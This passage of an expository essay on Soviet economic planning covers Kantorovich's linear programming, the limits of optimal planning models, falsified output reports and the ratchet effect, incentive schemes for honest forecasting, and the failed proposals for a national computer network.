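Vershik remembers a milder version of the same conflict. Plants could earn a bonus for collecting more waste for recycling, so a suggestion that reduced waste cost them money. Kantorovich's circle also tried to introduce optimisation at a locomotive works in Kolomna and at the Skorokhod and Kirov plants in Leningrad, but the people who might have been expected to want it resisted. In the carriage works, the mathematics was correct and saving steel looked like the obvious goal, but the factory had to meet a plan that also rewarded scrap.

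The standard transport problem is to decide which supplier should serve which customer so that the total haulage is cheapest. Gardner writes that even in the 1970s, when the methods were respectable, explicit programming was mostly confined to transport and related problems. The best-documented success concerns taxis, and it had as much to do with estimating demand as with programming. Around 1959 the authorities asked Kantorovich to look at taxi fares. He gathered 15 to 20 mathematicians, who worked through a large amount of data in a week and recommended, among other things, a starting charge. Kutateladze explains that combining this charge with a lower rate per kilometre made short trips profitable. The new fares took effect in 1961, and Vershik recalls that the predictions about demand proved accurate. Kutateladze and Vershik both admire Kantorovich, but the starting charge, at least,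 was visible to passengers on the meter.

The evidence that linear programming worked in the steel industry is weaker. Rolling mills differ in how fast they make each kind of product, so allocating orders among them resembles the plywood problem on a larger scale. Kantorovich wrote about it in *Optimal Utilization of Rolling and Pipe Mills* (1976). Gossnab, the supply committee, commissioned a computer system for the industry, which people often list among Kantorovich's successes. Boldyrev and Düppe find it unclear whether the system's programming model worked satisfactorily or did much for productivity. In the early 1980s, Kantorovich complained to the president of the Academy of Sciences that the number of industries using such calculations had fallen by half between one five-year plan and the next.

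### From the workshop to the nation

Kantorovich had wanted from the start to apply his methods to the national plan. The values of 3 and 2 in the furniture factory's goal came from outside, and if they are wrong, the factory will work efficiently towards the wrong end. Correct local plans need correct national prices, which in turn need an optimal national plan. He sent Gosplan a book-length version of this argument in 1942. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, the head of its statistical agency, replied that any practical use of it there was impossible. Ten years later a vice-rector of Leningrad University wrote to the premier, Georgy Malenkov, that Kantorovich's methods would raise national output by no less than 50 to 70 per cent. Gosplan rejected that too, except for the local uses.

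The mathematicians then built their own institutions. In 1958 Kantorovich and the statistician Vasily Nemchinov set up a laboratory with groups in Leningrad and Moscow. More than six hundred people came to their 1960 conference. In 1963 the Moscow group became the core of the Academy of Sciences' Central Economic-Mathematical Institute (CEMI).

National planners could use an input-output table, which records how much of every other branch's product each branch uses per unit of output. The earlier example of steel and coal, where each good needed some of the other, was an input-output table with two branches. Katsenelinboigen treats such tables as a special case of optimal planning in which there is only one way of making each good and no irreplaceable natural resource. Given the final uses of each good, planners can calculate from the table how much each branch must produce. This calculation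 replaces the rounds of correction, but it does not let planners choose between ways of making a good. To decide whether a power station should burn coal or gas, a planner needs a linear programme, which includes the alternatives, the limits on each fuel and a goal.

CEMI's economists wanted to run the whole country this way, through a System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE). From the mid-1960s they and their colleagues modelled the economy as a hierarchy of connected problems. In outline, the centre sets trial prices, and each unit below it works out the plan that earns the most profit at those prices. The centre adds up the results, raises the price of whatever is short, lowers the price of whatever is in surplus and sends the new prices down. This is the plywood method with ministries and factories in place of machines. Dantzig and Philip Wolfe had published a related procedure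 for splitting up large problems in 1960. Katsenelinboigen stresses that such a system has prices and profits but no market, because the centre computes the prices. He thinks the presence of prices and profits led some Western scholars to mistake the system's supporters for friends of the market.

Kantorovich considered the expectations of CEMI, and of SOFE in particular, exaggerated, according to his son-in-law, Joseph Romanovsky. After moving to Moscow in 1971, he worked mainly on transport and innovation and left the economy as a whole to others.

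Gosplan meanwhile built its own system, ASPR (the Russian abbreviation for "automated system of plan calculations"), out of computer work it had begun in the late 1960s. ASPR mainly put the planners' existing calculations on computers, whereas SOFE would have changed how the country made its plan. As with the estimates for rolled metal, the computers let Gosplan take account of many more products, but it still worked from norms.

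Gosplan also founded a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s, under what Katsenelinboigen describes as pressure from above, and reduced it to a subdepartment about ten years later. Gosplan's journal printed ten articles in its mathematical methods section in 1972, eight in 1977 and two in 1979. Statistical forecasting, which extends past trends and needs no goal, had more practical influence on long-range planning than optimisation did. It produced the unwelcome forecast that Soviet output per head would not exceed the American level by the 1990s.

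### Overconfidence in a formal model

If the goal is right, the coefficients are true and the constraints are complete, no plan does better than the solution of a linear programme. Planners are overconfident in a formal model when they trust its result more than its goal, coefficients and constraints warrant. Planners who use crude figures and treat the answer as crude are not overconfident, however bad the model. The computer prints the answer to the same number of decimal places however doubtful the conditions on the goal, coefficients and constraints are. If these three conditions are independent, a planner who is 80 per cent sure of each should be only about 51 per cent sure that they all hold.

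The promise to Malenkov looks overconfident by this definition. The plywood calculation found a gain of 5 per cent, using machine speeds the engineers had measured and a product mix somebody else had chosen. Results like this did not justify promising ten times as much from an entire economy.

A national plan is harder to trust than a factory's, first because somebody has to choose its goal. The plywood engineers took their proportions as given, but for a country somebody has to decide how many refrigerators a tank is worth. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), Koopmans pointed out that each noun and adjective in the phrase "best use of scarce resources" needs a definition, and that the definitions have to change with the circumstances. Viktor Novozhilov, an economist who shared the Lenin Prize with Kantorovich in 1965, avoided the problem by taking the list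 of final goods as fixed and minimising the labour needed to make them, which left the choice of goods to the politicians. Other economists tried to write down a measure of social utility.

Small disagreements about value can greatly change the best plan. In the furniture factory, 20 desks and 60 stools remain the best plan as long as a desk is worth between 2 and 4. At 4.1, the best plan is 50 desks and no stools. Soviet leaders changed their priorities in the middle of the year, and no solution could be more stable than those priorities. Katsenelinboigen makes the deeper objection that economic success depends partly on being able to limit what leaders want, which a model cannot do if it takes their wishes as its goal.

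The method also depends on technology being linear, so that half the output takes half the inputs. This is roughly true of peeling wood but not of a railway or a blast furnace, since half of one is no use. Suppose the factory needs 30 machine hours to set up before it can make any desks. The plan for 20 desks and 60 stools now takes 110 hours, more than the factory has. The best plan is to make 80 stools and no desks, so the set-up time changes which products the factory should make, not just how many. Gardner notes that moving from a plywood factory to the whole economy requires the production possibilities to form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. Kantorovich knew that many real decisions were indivisible or uncertain, and regarded the linear model as a starting point for more complicated ones.

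The models' constraints also left out goods that nobody had invented yet and included little about the people who supplied the numbers. Katsenelinboigen admits that supporters of optimal planning had implicitly assumed that factories wanted to report their capacity fully and accurately. A group under the control scientist A. Ya. Lerner tried to design incentives that would reward honest reporting, but Lerner lost his job after he asked to emigrate to Israel, and the work made little further progress.

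Kantorovich listed many of these difficulties himself in his Nobel lecture of December 1975, which *Las Matemáticas en Economía* (2007) gives in Spanish translation. Nobody had found a generally accepted way to formulate the national planning problem. Collecting data was the hardest stage, because no one had needed such figures before and they might be badly wrong or not exist. Consumers' preferences were harder to describe than production. Local managers were judged by actual prices, and if only one region adopted shadow prices, it would have friction with its neighbours. He also said that measuring how far the differences between a model and reality affected its results was especially important but usually got little attention.

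So the leading mathematician of the movement was not overconfident, at least by 1975. Katsenelinboigen puts more of the blame on political leaders who did not understand the methods. They liked the idea of using mathematics and computers to improve the economy without changing the political system, whereas reformers who wanted markets were asking them to give up power. Liberal critics were already warning in the 1960s that the mathematicians were building a "golden cage".

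### A rough optimum against a hand-made plan

The mathematical economists replied that Gosplan's existing plans also contained errors, and that a rough optimum might still be better than a plan made by hand. Katsenelinboigen argues that theory can improve a planner's intuition, and that an approximate choice in the right direction is worth more than a precise one in the wrong direction. Kantorovich suggested that planners could optimise production and leave consumption to experts using traditional methods, but he then remarked that so many "coulds" showed how far the problem was from a solution.

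The furniture factory example gives the reply some support. Suppose planners value a desk at 3 when its true value is 4.1. Their plan of 20 desks and 60 stools is worth 202, compared with 205 for the best plan and 183 for a cautious hand-made plan of 30 desks and 30 stools. The mistake about the goal leads planners to choose the wrong plan, but it reduces the plan's value by less than 2 per cent.

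Mistakes in the coefficients are more dangerous, because an optimal plan leaves nothing in reserve. If a desk really takes 2.2 units of timber, the computed plan needs 104 units, but the factory has only 100, so four customers will not get their stools. In a national plan the missing goods might be bearings, and the shortage would spread to every factory waiting for them. The hand-made plan needs only 96 units, so its inefficiency also serves as a reserve. But the mathematicians can include a reserve too. If they plan for 95 units of timber instead of 100, the computed plan is 15 desks and 65 stools. Even if each desk takes 2.2 units, this plan needs only 98, and at the original values it is worth 175, against 150 for the hand-made plan. The reply therefore holds if planners know roughly how wrong their figures may be, and in a single workshop they can find out by measuring.

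Natural resources are the best real example of prices that could be improved without finding an exact national optimum. Soviet planners had treated land, water and forests as free, though zero was clearly the wrong price for scarce water. Kantorovich's calculations put prices on these resources, and Gardner reports that Kantorovich counted the adoption of this reform among his greatest successes. Katsenelinboigen proposed using theory in this way, by guessing a rent for natural resources and then tracing its effects on the prices of goods and the state budget.

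Gosplan never tested the reply on the whole economy, because it never replaced its own plan with a computed optimum. Katsenelinboigen writes that when people managed to build practical models, the system rejected them "as if they were a foreign body". Even at the academy that trained deputy ministers, teachers taught optimal planning mainly as setting up and solving particular problems, and did little to improve the rough judgments their students went back to making.

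## Inaccurate and falsified data in planning

Gosplan relied on the same reports from factories and farms whether it made its plans by computer or by hand. Kantorovich had worried about figures that nobody had collected before, but figures that planners had collected for decades could also be badly wrong. Data fidelity is how closely the figures that reach a decision-maker match the facts. In Soviet planning, aggregation, delay, clerical error and deliberate falsification all reduced it, and computers could help with some of these problems much more than others.

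### How figures went wrong

Aggregation combines different products into one total, which can hide a shortage. Suppose a balance shows 100 tonnes of steel produced and 100 tonnes needed. Users need 60 tonnes of sheet and 40 of pipe, but the mills produce 80 of sheet and 20 of pipe. The totals are correct, but users are still 20 tonnes short of pipe.

The British economist Alec Nove estimated that there were about 12 million distinct Soviet products, counting every size and grade. That was roughly 6,000 for each of Gosplan's 2,000 or so balances. Gossnab and the ministries drew up tens of thousands more balances, but each of these still covered a few hundred products on average.

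To move between these levels, offices had to agree on product names. A ministry and a supply agency could list the same bolt under different names, and a computer would then treat it as two goods. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet specialists compiled an all-Union classification of industrial and agricultural products with ten-digit codes. The first six digits placed a product in increasingly narrow groups, and the last four identified the item. Ministries also kept using their own codes. Even a perfect classification would only have let planners split a total without losing track of the parts, and somebody would still have had to decide the total itself, such as how much pipe the country needed.

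A figure that was accurate when it was reported can be wrong by the time planners use it. If a factory's output grows by 6 per cent a year, a report six months old understates it by about 3 per cent. Planners can correct for steady growth, but not for unexpected changes since the report, such as a furnace breaking down.

Clerks also misread and miscopied numbers, but these errors went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in large totals. Suppose 100 factories each make 1,000 tonnes, and each report is off by about 50 tonnes, up or down at random. The error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of factories, so the total of 100,000 tonnes is off by about 500 tonnes. If every factory deliberately adds 50 tonnes, the total is off by 5,000 tonnes.

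Soviet managers used the word *pripiski*, from a verb meaning "to add on", for false additions to reported output that made a plan appear fulfilled. These are harder to find than a misplaced decimal point because the person who invents the figure tries to make it plausible.

### Why managers lied in both directions

Factory directors wanted to understate their capacity when the ministry set targets and overstate their output when it counted the results. The bonus system made this worthwhile. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009), a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the target lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. The last percentage point before the target was therefore worth far more to him than any other.

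A low target was the safest way to earn the bonus, so directors hid machines, materials and workers that they could use in an emergency. Planners would have used any reserve they knew about. Party investigators found a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan by using more equipment than it was allowed. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan sowed undeclared land, which also made its yields look higher than they were.

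If the reserves ran out, the director could report output that didn't exist. The records of 16 of Harrison's cases include the result the manager falsely claimed. The lowest claim was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent. The sample is small and includes only people who were caught, but claims this close to the plan fit the incentives well, since a larger claim would have brought a higher target the next year.

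Understating capacity and overstating output do not cancel out. Suppose a factory can make 120 units, understates its capacity and receives a target of 100. Its supplies then fail, and it makes 97 but reports 100. The ministry's figure is wrong about both the factory's capacity and its output, and the report does not show by how much.

### The ratchet effect

Planners commonly based new targets on last year's results. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning. When good results this year raise next year's target, the resulting loss of effort is called the ratchet effect.

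Suppose a director earns a bonus *b* for each unit above his target. By working harder he can make one extra unit this year, and his output in later years will be the same whether he does or not. The ministry adds a share λ of the extra unit to every later target, so he earns λ*b* less in each later year. He values a rouble next year at δ of a rouble now, a rouble in two years at δ², and so on. His gain from the extra unit is

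*b* − λ*b*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = *b*(1 − λδ/(1 − δ)).

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the sum in brackets is 4. The extra unit earns him *b* now but loses him 2*b* later, a net loss of *b*. A bigger bonus increases the net loss, because *b* multiplies both the reward and the later losses. At this discount factor, he gains from extra effort only if the ministry adds less than a quarter of the increase to later targets.

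The result also depends on how long the director expects to stay. If he will leave after three more years, he loses about 0.98*b*, and producing the extra unit is just worthwhile. A ministry could therefore weaken the ratchet by moving directors often. But a director who expects to move soon is also tempted to report output that doesn't exist and leave before anyone notices. Harrison found frauds of this kind in the party's files.

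Real bonuses were less regular than the formula. A director who was going to miss his target anyway might prefer to miss it badly, hoping for a lower one next time. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in Soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question whether managers who also receive a fixed bonus for reaching the target would hold back as economists usually assume.

Competition for workers can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which the effect was substantial without labour market competition but almost disappeared with it. Soviet directors had no such protection, because they could not move their factories to a ministry that promised to leave their targets unchanged.

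A factory that revealed its reserves could end up worse off, as the Shchekino chemical works did. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, describes how the government let the works cut its staff from 1967 and share the saved wages among the remaining workers. Within three years it had shed about 15 per cent of its workers, and output per worker had more than doubled. Ministers and planners then changed the rules and took back much of the gain, but still expected the factory to keep up its new productivity. By the early 1980s reports described it as impoverished and failing. Officially, 11,000 enterprises had adopted the system by then, but Harrison thinks most complied only on paper and kept their spare workers in another part of the plant.

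### Targets by weight and by value

A manager could also meet a target but defeat its purpose without falsifying any figures. Suppose a factory has to make 10 tonnes of nails. It can make ten million nails of one gram each or a hundred thousand of 100 grams each, and the big ones take much less work. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a factory that had fulfilled its plan with one gigantic nail. If planners set the target by number instead of weight, the factory has a reason to make tiny nails.

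This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When officials use an indicator to control people's behaviour, people respond in ways that distort the indicator. Better auditing does not help, because an auditor who visits the nail factory will find exactly 10 tonnes of nails.

Most enterprises made too many kinds of product for a single target in tonnes, so planners gave them targets for the gross value of output, the total value of what they made at official prices. Gross value includes materials, so a coat made with 60 roubles' worth of cloth and 40 roubles' worth of work counts as 100 roubles. If the cloth is worth 110 roubles, the coat counts as 150, although the tailors have done no more work. The same cloth can also count twice. An enterprise that both weaves the cloth and sews the coat reports 100 roubles, but if two enterprises divide the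 work, the first reports 60 and the second reports 100, for a total of 160.

Harrison (1997), in *Soviet industrial production, 1928–1950*, found that enterprises could also exploit the way their products were priced. They valued a new product at its cost in the first months of production, when costs were high. This "unchanged" price stayed the same after mass production lowered costs, so a factory could fulfil its plan with less effort by making new products. In some branches, several grades of a product had one average price, which favoured making the worst grade.

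The 1965 reform was meant to replace gross output with measures such as sales. Managers had more freedom to respond to prices, but prices still bore little relation to what goods cost to make or how badly people needed them. Some factories stopped making necessary goods that had become unprofitable, and planners went back to giving direct orders.

### False figures in the furniture factory

Linear programming does not protect against false inputs. In the furniture factory, a desk takes twice as much timber as a stool. With 100 units of timber and 80 machine hours, the best plan was 20 desks and 60 stools, worth 180.

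Suppose the director hides 20 of the 80 hours. The planners maximise 3*x* + 2*y* subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 and *x* + *y* ≤ 60, and get 40 desks and 20 stools, worth 160. The loss is 20, which equals the 20 hidden hours multiplied by their shadow price of 1. The mix of products changes much more than the value, with twice as many desks and a third as many stools. The director can easily carry out this plan and has 20 hours left for breakdowns.

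Now suppose he reports his hours honestly but claims 100 units of timber when he has 80. The planners order 20 desks and 60 stools, which is more than he has timber for. If he finishes the desks first, he has timber for only 40 stools, and the output is worth 140. The planners would have ordered 80 stools, worth 160, if they had known about the shortage.

Underreported hours are harder to detect than missing stools, which customers soon notice. Planners might try to correct for underreporting by assuming that every factory hides a quarter of its capacity. They would then credit a factory that honestly reported 80 hours with about 107 and order 100 stools, which would take 20 hours more than it has. The correction works only for factories that underreport, and it gives honest directors a good reason to start doing so.

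### Fraud in the archives

The best evidence on pripiski comes from two sets of secret records in Harrison's study of accounting fraud. The first set comes from a crackdown that the government ordered in July 1946. Courts held 160 trials over the following months, and justice ministries sent Moscow summaries of 59 of them. The second set comes from the party's control commission, which investigated members' misconduct. Its files cover 101 alleged frauds between 1943 and 1962, and its investigators upheld 88 of the allegations.

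The average fraud was 25 per cent of the plan in the ten trials with a known figure, and 22 per cent in 29 of the party's cases. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 roubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party's cases, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 roubles.

Former Soviet officials who emigrated had described a different pattern, with much minor cheating and very little on a large scale. Harrison thinks both pictures are right, because the files contain only the cases serious enough to reach Moscow. To estimate what is missing, he uses a ratio from surveys of scientists, in which 2 per cent admitted inventing data and 34 per cent admitted lesser malpractice. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, unreported small frauds must have outnumbered the reported ones by a hundred to one or more. The inference is reasonable, but no Soviet record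 confirms the ratio.

One common way to falsify reports was to count the next month's output. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not complete the plan until 15 September. At the end of September it reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment with 44 per cent of the month's work still to do, and it finished that work in the middle of October. The regional party secretary knew and helped to cover up the shortfall. The minister congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble. The factory did eventually build the tanks, so its reports misstated the timing of output more than the total.

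In other cases the goods never existed. In November 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, which the farms were supposedly storing until spring. The state purchasing office paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne. In the spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver and bought back the missing ones at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. They had received 680,000 roubles and paid 1.4 million, a loss of 720,000. The farms had receipts for their deliveries, and the purchasing office had records of potatoes bought and sold at the planned margin.

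Frauds in which buyer and seller colluded involved more than 12 people on average. None appear in the wartime files, but by the late 1950s they had become the most common kind of fraud.

### Ryazan meat and Uzbek cotton

In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. National deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan province near Moscow, promised to triple his province's deliveries in a single year, and Khrushchev endorsed the promise in public. Other regions followed with promises of their own.

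Ryazan's farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as if they had already happened, and provinces passed the same meat between them, so it was counted more than once. A province could fill a gap by buying meat from its neighbours, but only until they needed it to meet their own promises. The affair became a public scandal in January 1961. Larionov killed himself, other regional leaders lost their posts, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

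Harrison compares the affair to a financial bubble. In his account, managers copied others who were getting away with inflated promises, while steady growth in the 1950s made everyone less suspicious. The party's files support part of this, because the frauds became larger as well as more numerous towards 1960. A crackdown alone would tend to turn up more small cases, so the increase probably reflects more cheating and not just more inspectors. The files seldom record managers' motives, so it is harder to establish whether they were copying one another.

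The Uzbek cotton affair was on a larger scale. Under Sharof Rashidov, who led the republic's Communist Party from 1959 until his death in 1983, Uzbekistan reported ever larger harvests and promised Moscow 6 million tonnes a year. Soviet investigators later concluded that officials had invented several million tonnes in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Farms and processing plants recorded cotton that nobody had picked. Managers at textile mills elsewhere in the Soviet Union took bribes to sign for it, and could then write off the missing fibre as waste.

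Courts convicted thousands of people, including Leonid Brezhnev's son-in-law. But the totals come from prosecutors working in a political campaign, and some defendants said that investigators had forced them to confess. The affair is good evidence that officials could report false harvest figures for years, but the exact size of the falsification is less certain.

### How far the growth figures were wrong

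In February 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin published an article called "The Cunning Figure" in the literary monthly *Novy mir*. Official statistics showed Soviet national income growing nearly ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, but Khanin and Selyunin calculated that it had grown six- or sevenfold. The official figure implies average growth of about 8 per cent a year, and their estimate implies a little over 3 per cent.

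Harrison's 2002 chapter sets the official growth rates beside figures that Khanin published in 1988 and those of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA):

| Period | Official (% a year) | Khanin (% a year) | CIA (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
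| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The CIA measured gross national product, which includes services that the other two columns leave out. Even so, Khanin and the CIA both estimate average growth of 3.8 per cent a year over the whole period, but Khanin estimates faster growth in the 1950s and near-stagnation by the early 1980s.

Pripiski cannot explain most of the gap between the official figures and Khanin's. National income in 1987 was nearly 11 times its 1950 level by the official growth rates and about 4 times by Khanin's. For pripiski to account for the whole difference, reports in 1987 would have had to show about 2.7 times the true output, assuming every report in 1950 was honest. Factories could not have invented that much output without their customers noticing.

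If managers overstate output by the same percentage every year, say 5 per cent, the reported level is too high but the growth rate is correct. Nove called this the law of "equal cheating". Harrison's fraud cases show that cheating was unequal, with waves in wartime, in Stalin's last years and around 1960. He concludes that fraud probably distorted the figures for particular years but had little effect on long-run growth rates.

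Hidden inflation explains the official output figures better than outright invention does. When factories replaced old products with new ones at higher official prices, statisticians recorded part of the price increase as extra output. In his 1997 paper on industrial production, Harrison notes that Western economists had looked for such distortions because invention alone did not seem enough to explain the figures. Changes of method also inflated the figures. For some years statisticians measured the grain crop standing in the field, including what farms later lost at harvest, and compared it with earlier figures for grain in the barn.

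Khanin relied heavily on physical indicators, such as materials and energy use, which avoid false prices but can miss improvements in quality. Harrison prefers the CIA's figures because its methods were more open to inspection, and he complains that critics in the late 1980s found low estimates credible simply because they were low. In *Whether Soviet Economy Needs to Be Protected by the Crafty Figures?*, Khanin replied to a defender of the CIA that some of the American experts the defender cited had never worked on Soviet macroeconomic statistics. All three series nonetheless show growth slowing sharply from the 1950s to the early 1980s.

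### What enterprise computers changed

In a typical enterprise with an ASU, the computer handled wages, stocks and reports on the plan. Foremen and storekeepers filled in paper forms as before, and operators punched the figures onto cards or tape.

Computers helped reduce clerical errors and delays. They added correctly, and programmers could make them reject part numbers that did not exist. They could also finish monthly reports sooner and record separately the sizes and grades that a clerk would have combined. Punching the data onto cards introduced new mistakes, but operators could catch many of them by typing the figures twice.

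Computers did little to prevent falsification, because it happened before the figures reached the machine. If the Chelyabinsk tank factory had owned a computer in 1943, someone would still have falsely entered the August plan as complete on 31 August. In refineries and steelworks, instruments fed some measurements straight into a computer, which made those readings harder to fake. But the director signed the report to the ministry and the computing centre's staff worked for him, so he could still falsify the report.

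Computers could have been more useful for comparing records from different places. The receipts for the Ovruch potatoes passed every check, but the farms' losses were real. On 1 October 1960, Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million, which is hard to reconcile with the province's claim of record meat sales. Any office willing to compare the figures could have seen this without a computer. The party's control commission admitted in 1961 that it had received warnings about false reports in agriculture but had neither collated the documents nor told the Central Committee.

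### Audits and cross-checks

The control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year in the late 1950s and investigated about 1,000. Very few concerned false reporting. People who knew about a fraud usually worked for the person committing it, and they could expect retaliation if they complained.

Penalties were normally light. In four out of five of the party's proven cases, offenders faced nothing worse than a transfer to another post, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and its punishment. The courts were much harsher during the crackdown of 1946–47, when they sentenced four people to death, but the trials almost stopped within a year. A Soviet statistical official said in 1989 that "the gunfire on pripiski is concentrated on petty targets".

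Higher officials had reasons to be lenient, since they needed good results from the factories below them and experienced managers were hard to replace. Harrison adds that lying could do less harm than obeying the plan. If Larionov had slaughtered more animals and fabricated less of the reported meat output, Ryazan would have come closer to its target, but consumers would have been worse off later. This is a fair defence of the lie once the target was fixed, but false reports of success had also persuaded other regions to adopt similar targets.

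Planners could also compare a supplier's report with its customer's. This works well when the two have opposite interests, as when a customer has paid for steel that never came. But in the Soviet economy, both often needed the same delivery to appear in the books. The purchasing office in Ovruch had a plan for buying potatoes and the farms had one for selling them, so the cross-check did not prevent fraud, though it did require more people to take part.

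### Paying managers for honest forecasts

From 1971 the government tried to reward enterprises for honesty. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* analyses the scheme in three steps. The ministry first proposes a tentative target *T* and a bonus fund *F*. The enterprise then chooses its own target *P*, which sets its planned bonus at *F* + β(*P* − *T*). Finally, it produces *y*. The bonus rises by α for each unit above *P* or falls by γ for each unit below it. The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ.

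Suppose *T* is 100 units, *F* is 1,000 roubles, and α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13. The director knows that he can make 120 units:

| Target he chooses | Planned bonus (roubles) | Adjustment (roubles) | Final bonus (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 140 | 1,400 | −260 | 1,140 |

A manager earns the most by reporting truthfully how much he can produce. Each unit he makes but leaves out of the plan earns him 7 roubles instead of 10, and each unit he promises but cannot make earns him 10 roubles but costs him 13.

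A director who is unsure of his output should raise his target until the expected gain from one more unit is zero. Let *p* be the probability that he will meet the target. Promising another unit earns him β − α if he can deliver it and costs him γ − β if he cannot, so he stops where *p*(β − α) = (1 − *p*)(γ − β). This gives *p* = (γ − β)/(γ − α). In the example *p* is one half, so he promises his median forecast. A director who dislikes risk will promise somewhat less.

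Weitzman thought the scheme clever but saw that it did not remove the ratchet. If a director honestly promises 120, the ministry will start from a higher tentative target next time. The rules were supposed to keep tentative targets and coefficients fixed for a whole five-year plan, which delays the penalty. Assuming the earlier values of λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, and that later targets rise only when the next five-year plan begins, an extra unit in the first year brings the director a net gain of about 0.18 of its immediate bonus. In the second year he roughly breaks even, and in the fifth he loses as much as he would under annual targets. Even the small first-year gain depends on the ministry keeping its promise to hold the terms fixed for five years, and the managers at Shchekino had learned not to rely on such promises.

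Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods to study how planners and enterprises would react to each other. Miller and Murrell (1984), in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, argued that no optimal bonus formula exists if planners also care about the distribution of income, because bonuses that produce efficient results also fix how much each manager earns. Weitzman had noted that Soviet authorities sometimes adjusted incentive schemes to reduce differences between enterprises, which weakened the incentives.

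The scheme also assumes that the ministry can observe what the factory produces. It rewards an honest forecast but pays the bonus on reported output. In the example, a director who promises 120 units and makes 110 can gain 130 roubles by reporting the full 120.

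## OGAS: why the national computer network was not built

Gosplan could see only the figures that factories and ministries reported to it. From 1959, several Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network that would let planners look up production records directly. Many officials had a reason to dislike the idea, because an office can use its figures to bargain only while no one else has them.

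Suppose a ministry needs 900 tonnes of steel and asks Gosplan for 1,100. Gosplan cannot check the request, so it cuts every ministry's request by a tenth. The ministry gets 990 tonnes and keeps the extra 90 as a reserve. A ministry that asks for only the 900 it needs gets 810 and has to leave machines idle. If a network let Gosplan read every factory's stock records, both ministries would get 900, and the first would lose its reserve. Since Soviet ministries commonly asked for more than they needed, most of them stood to lose from the network.

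### Kitov's letters to Khrushchev

Anatoly Kitov, the colonel who had helped to rehabilitate cybernetics, directed research at the Defence Ministry's Computer Centre No. 1. In 1958 he outlined a "unified state network of computing centres" in a popular pamphlet, and on 7 January 1959 he sent the pamphlet to Khrushchev with a letter. According to computer-museum.ru's *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, he urged the government to replace "manual and personal forms of management" with automated systems. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) reports that the letter led a commission under Aksel Berg to draft a resolution to speed up computer production. The leadership approved the resolution, but it did not provide for a network.

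Kitov wrote again in the autumn, enclosing a detailed plan, later known as the "Red Book". The country had few computers, and the armed forces had many of the best ones, with trained staff to look after them. Kitov proposed to link all the computing centres into one network that military personnel would run. It would work mainly on economic problems in peacetime and switch to defence in an emergency. He also attacked the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers.

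The Central Committee sent the report to the Defence Ministry, which appointed a commission of about 30 of its own generals and officers to assess it. Vladimir Isaev, an engineer who worked under Kitov and attended the hearings, describes them in computer-museum.ru's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*. He says the chairman, Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky, never came to a sitting. Members read out and criticised fragments of the report, but nobody else could read the whole text. At the closing meeting Kitov pointed out that two thirds of the speakers had supported his main ideas and criticisms in principle, but the commission still rejected the project.

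Kitov later said the commission's stated reason was that military and civilian tasks should not be mixed, but he suspected that its members really feared people in power would lose their jobs because of computers. Isaev remembers that Kitov was also accused of disgracing the ministry's leaders and of leaving no place in his project for the leading role of the Communist Party. In mid-1960 the party expelled him and the ministry dismissed him from the computer centre. Isaev dates this to June, while *From Cybernetics and Automated Management Systems to Digital Economics* (Kitov, Muzychkin and Nedelkin, 2020) puts the expulsion in July.

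These accounts come from Kitov himself, a subordinate who defended him at the hearings, and a book co-written by his son Vladimir. The commission's members might have described the hearings differently. Even by these accounts, Kitov combined his proposal with an attack on the officials who would judge it, so it is hard to know whether they would have accepted the network without the criticism.

A later episode suggests that they would not. In the mid-1960s economists asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. Baltic Worlds quotes the reply from the memoirs of Nikolai Fedorenko, the director of CEMI, the mathematical economists' institute. The officers said they got as much money as they asked for and the economists got nothing, and added, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Here the officers were protecting a budget and had no need to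 hide any figures.

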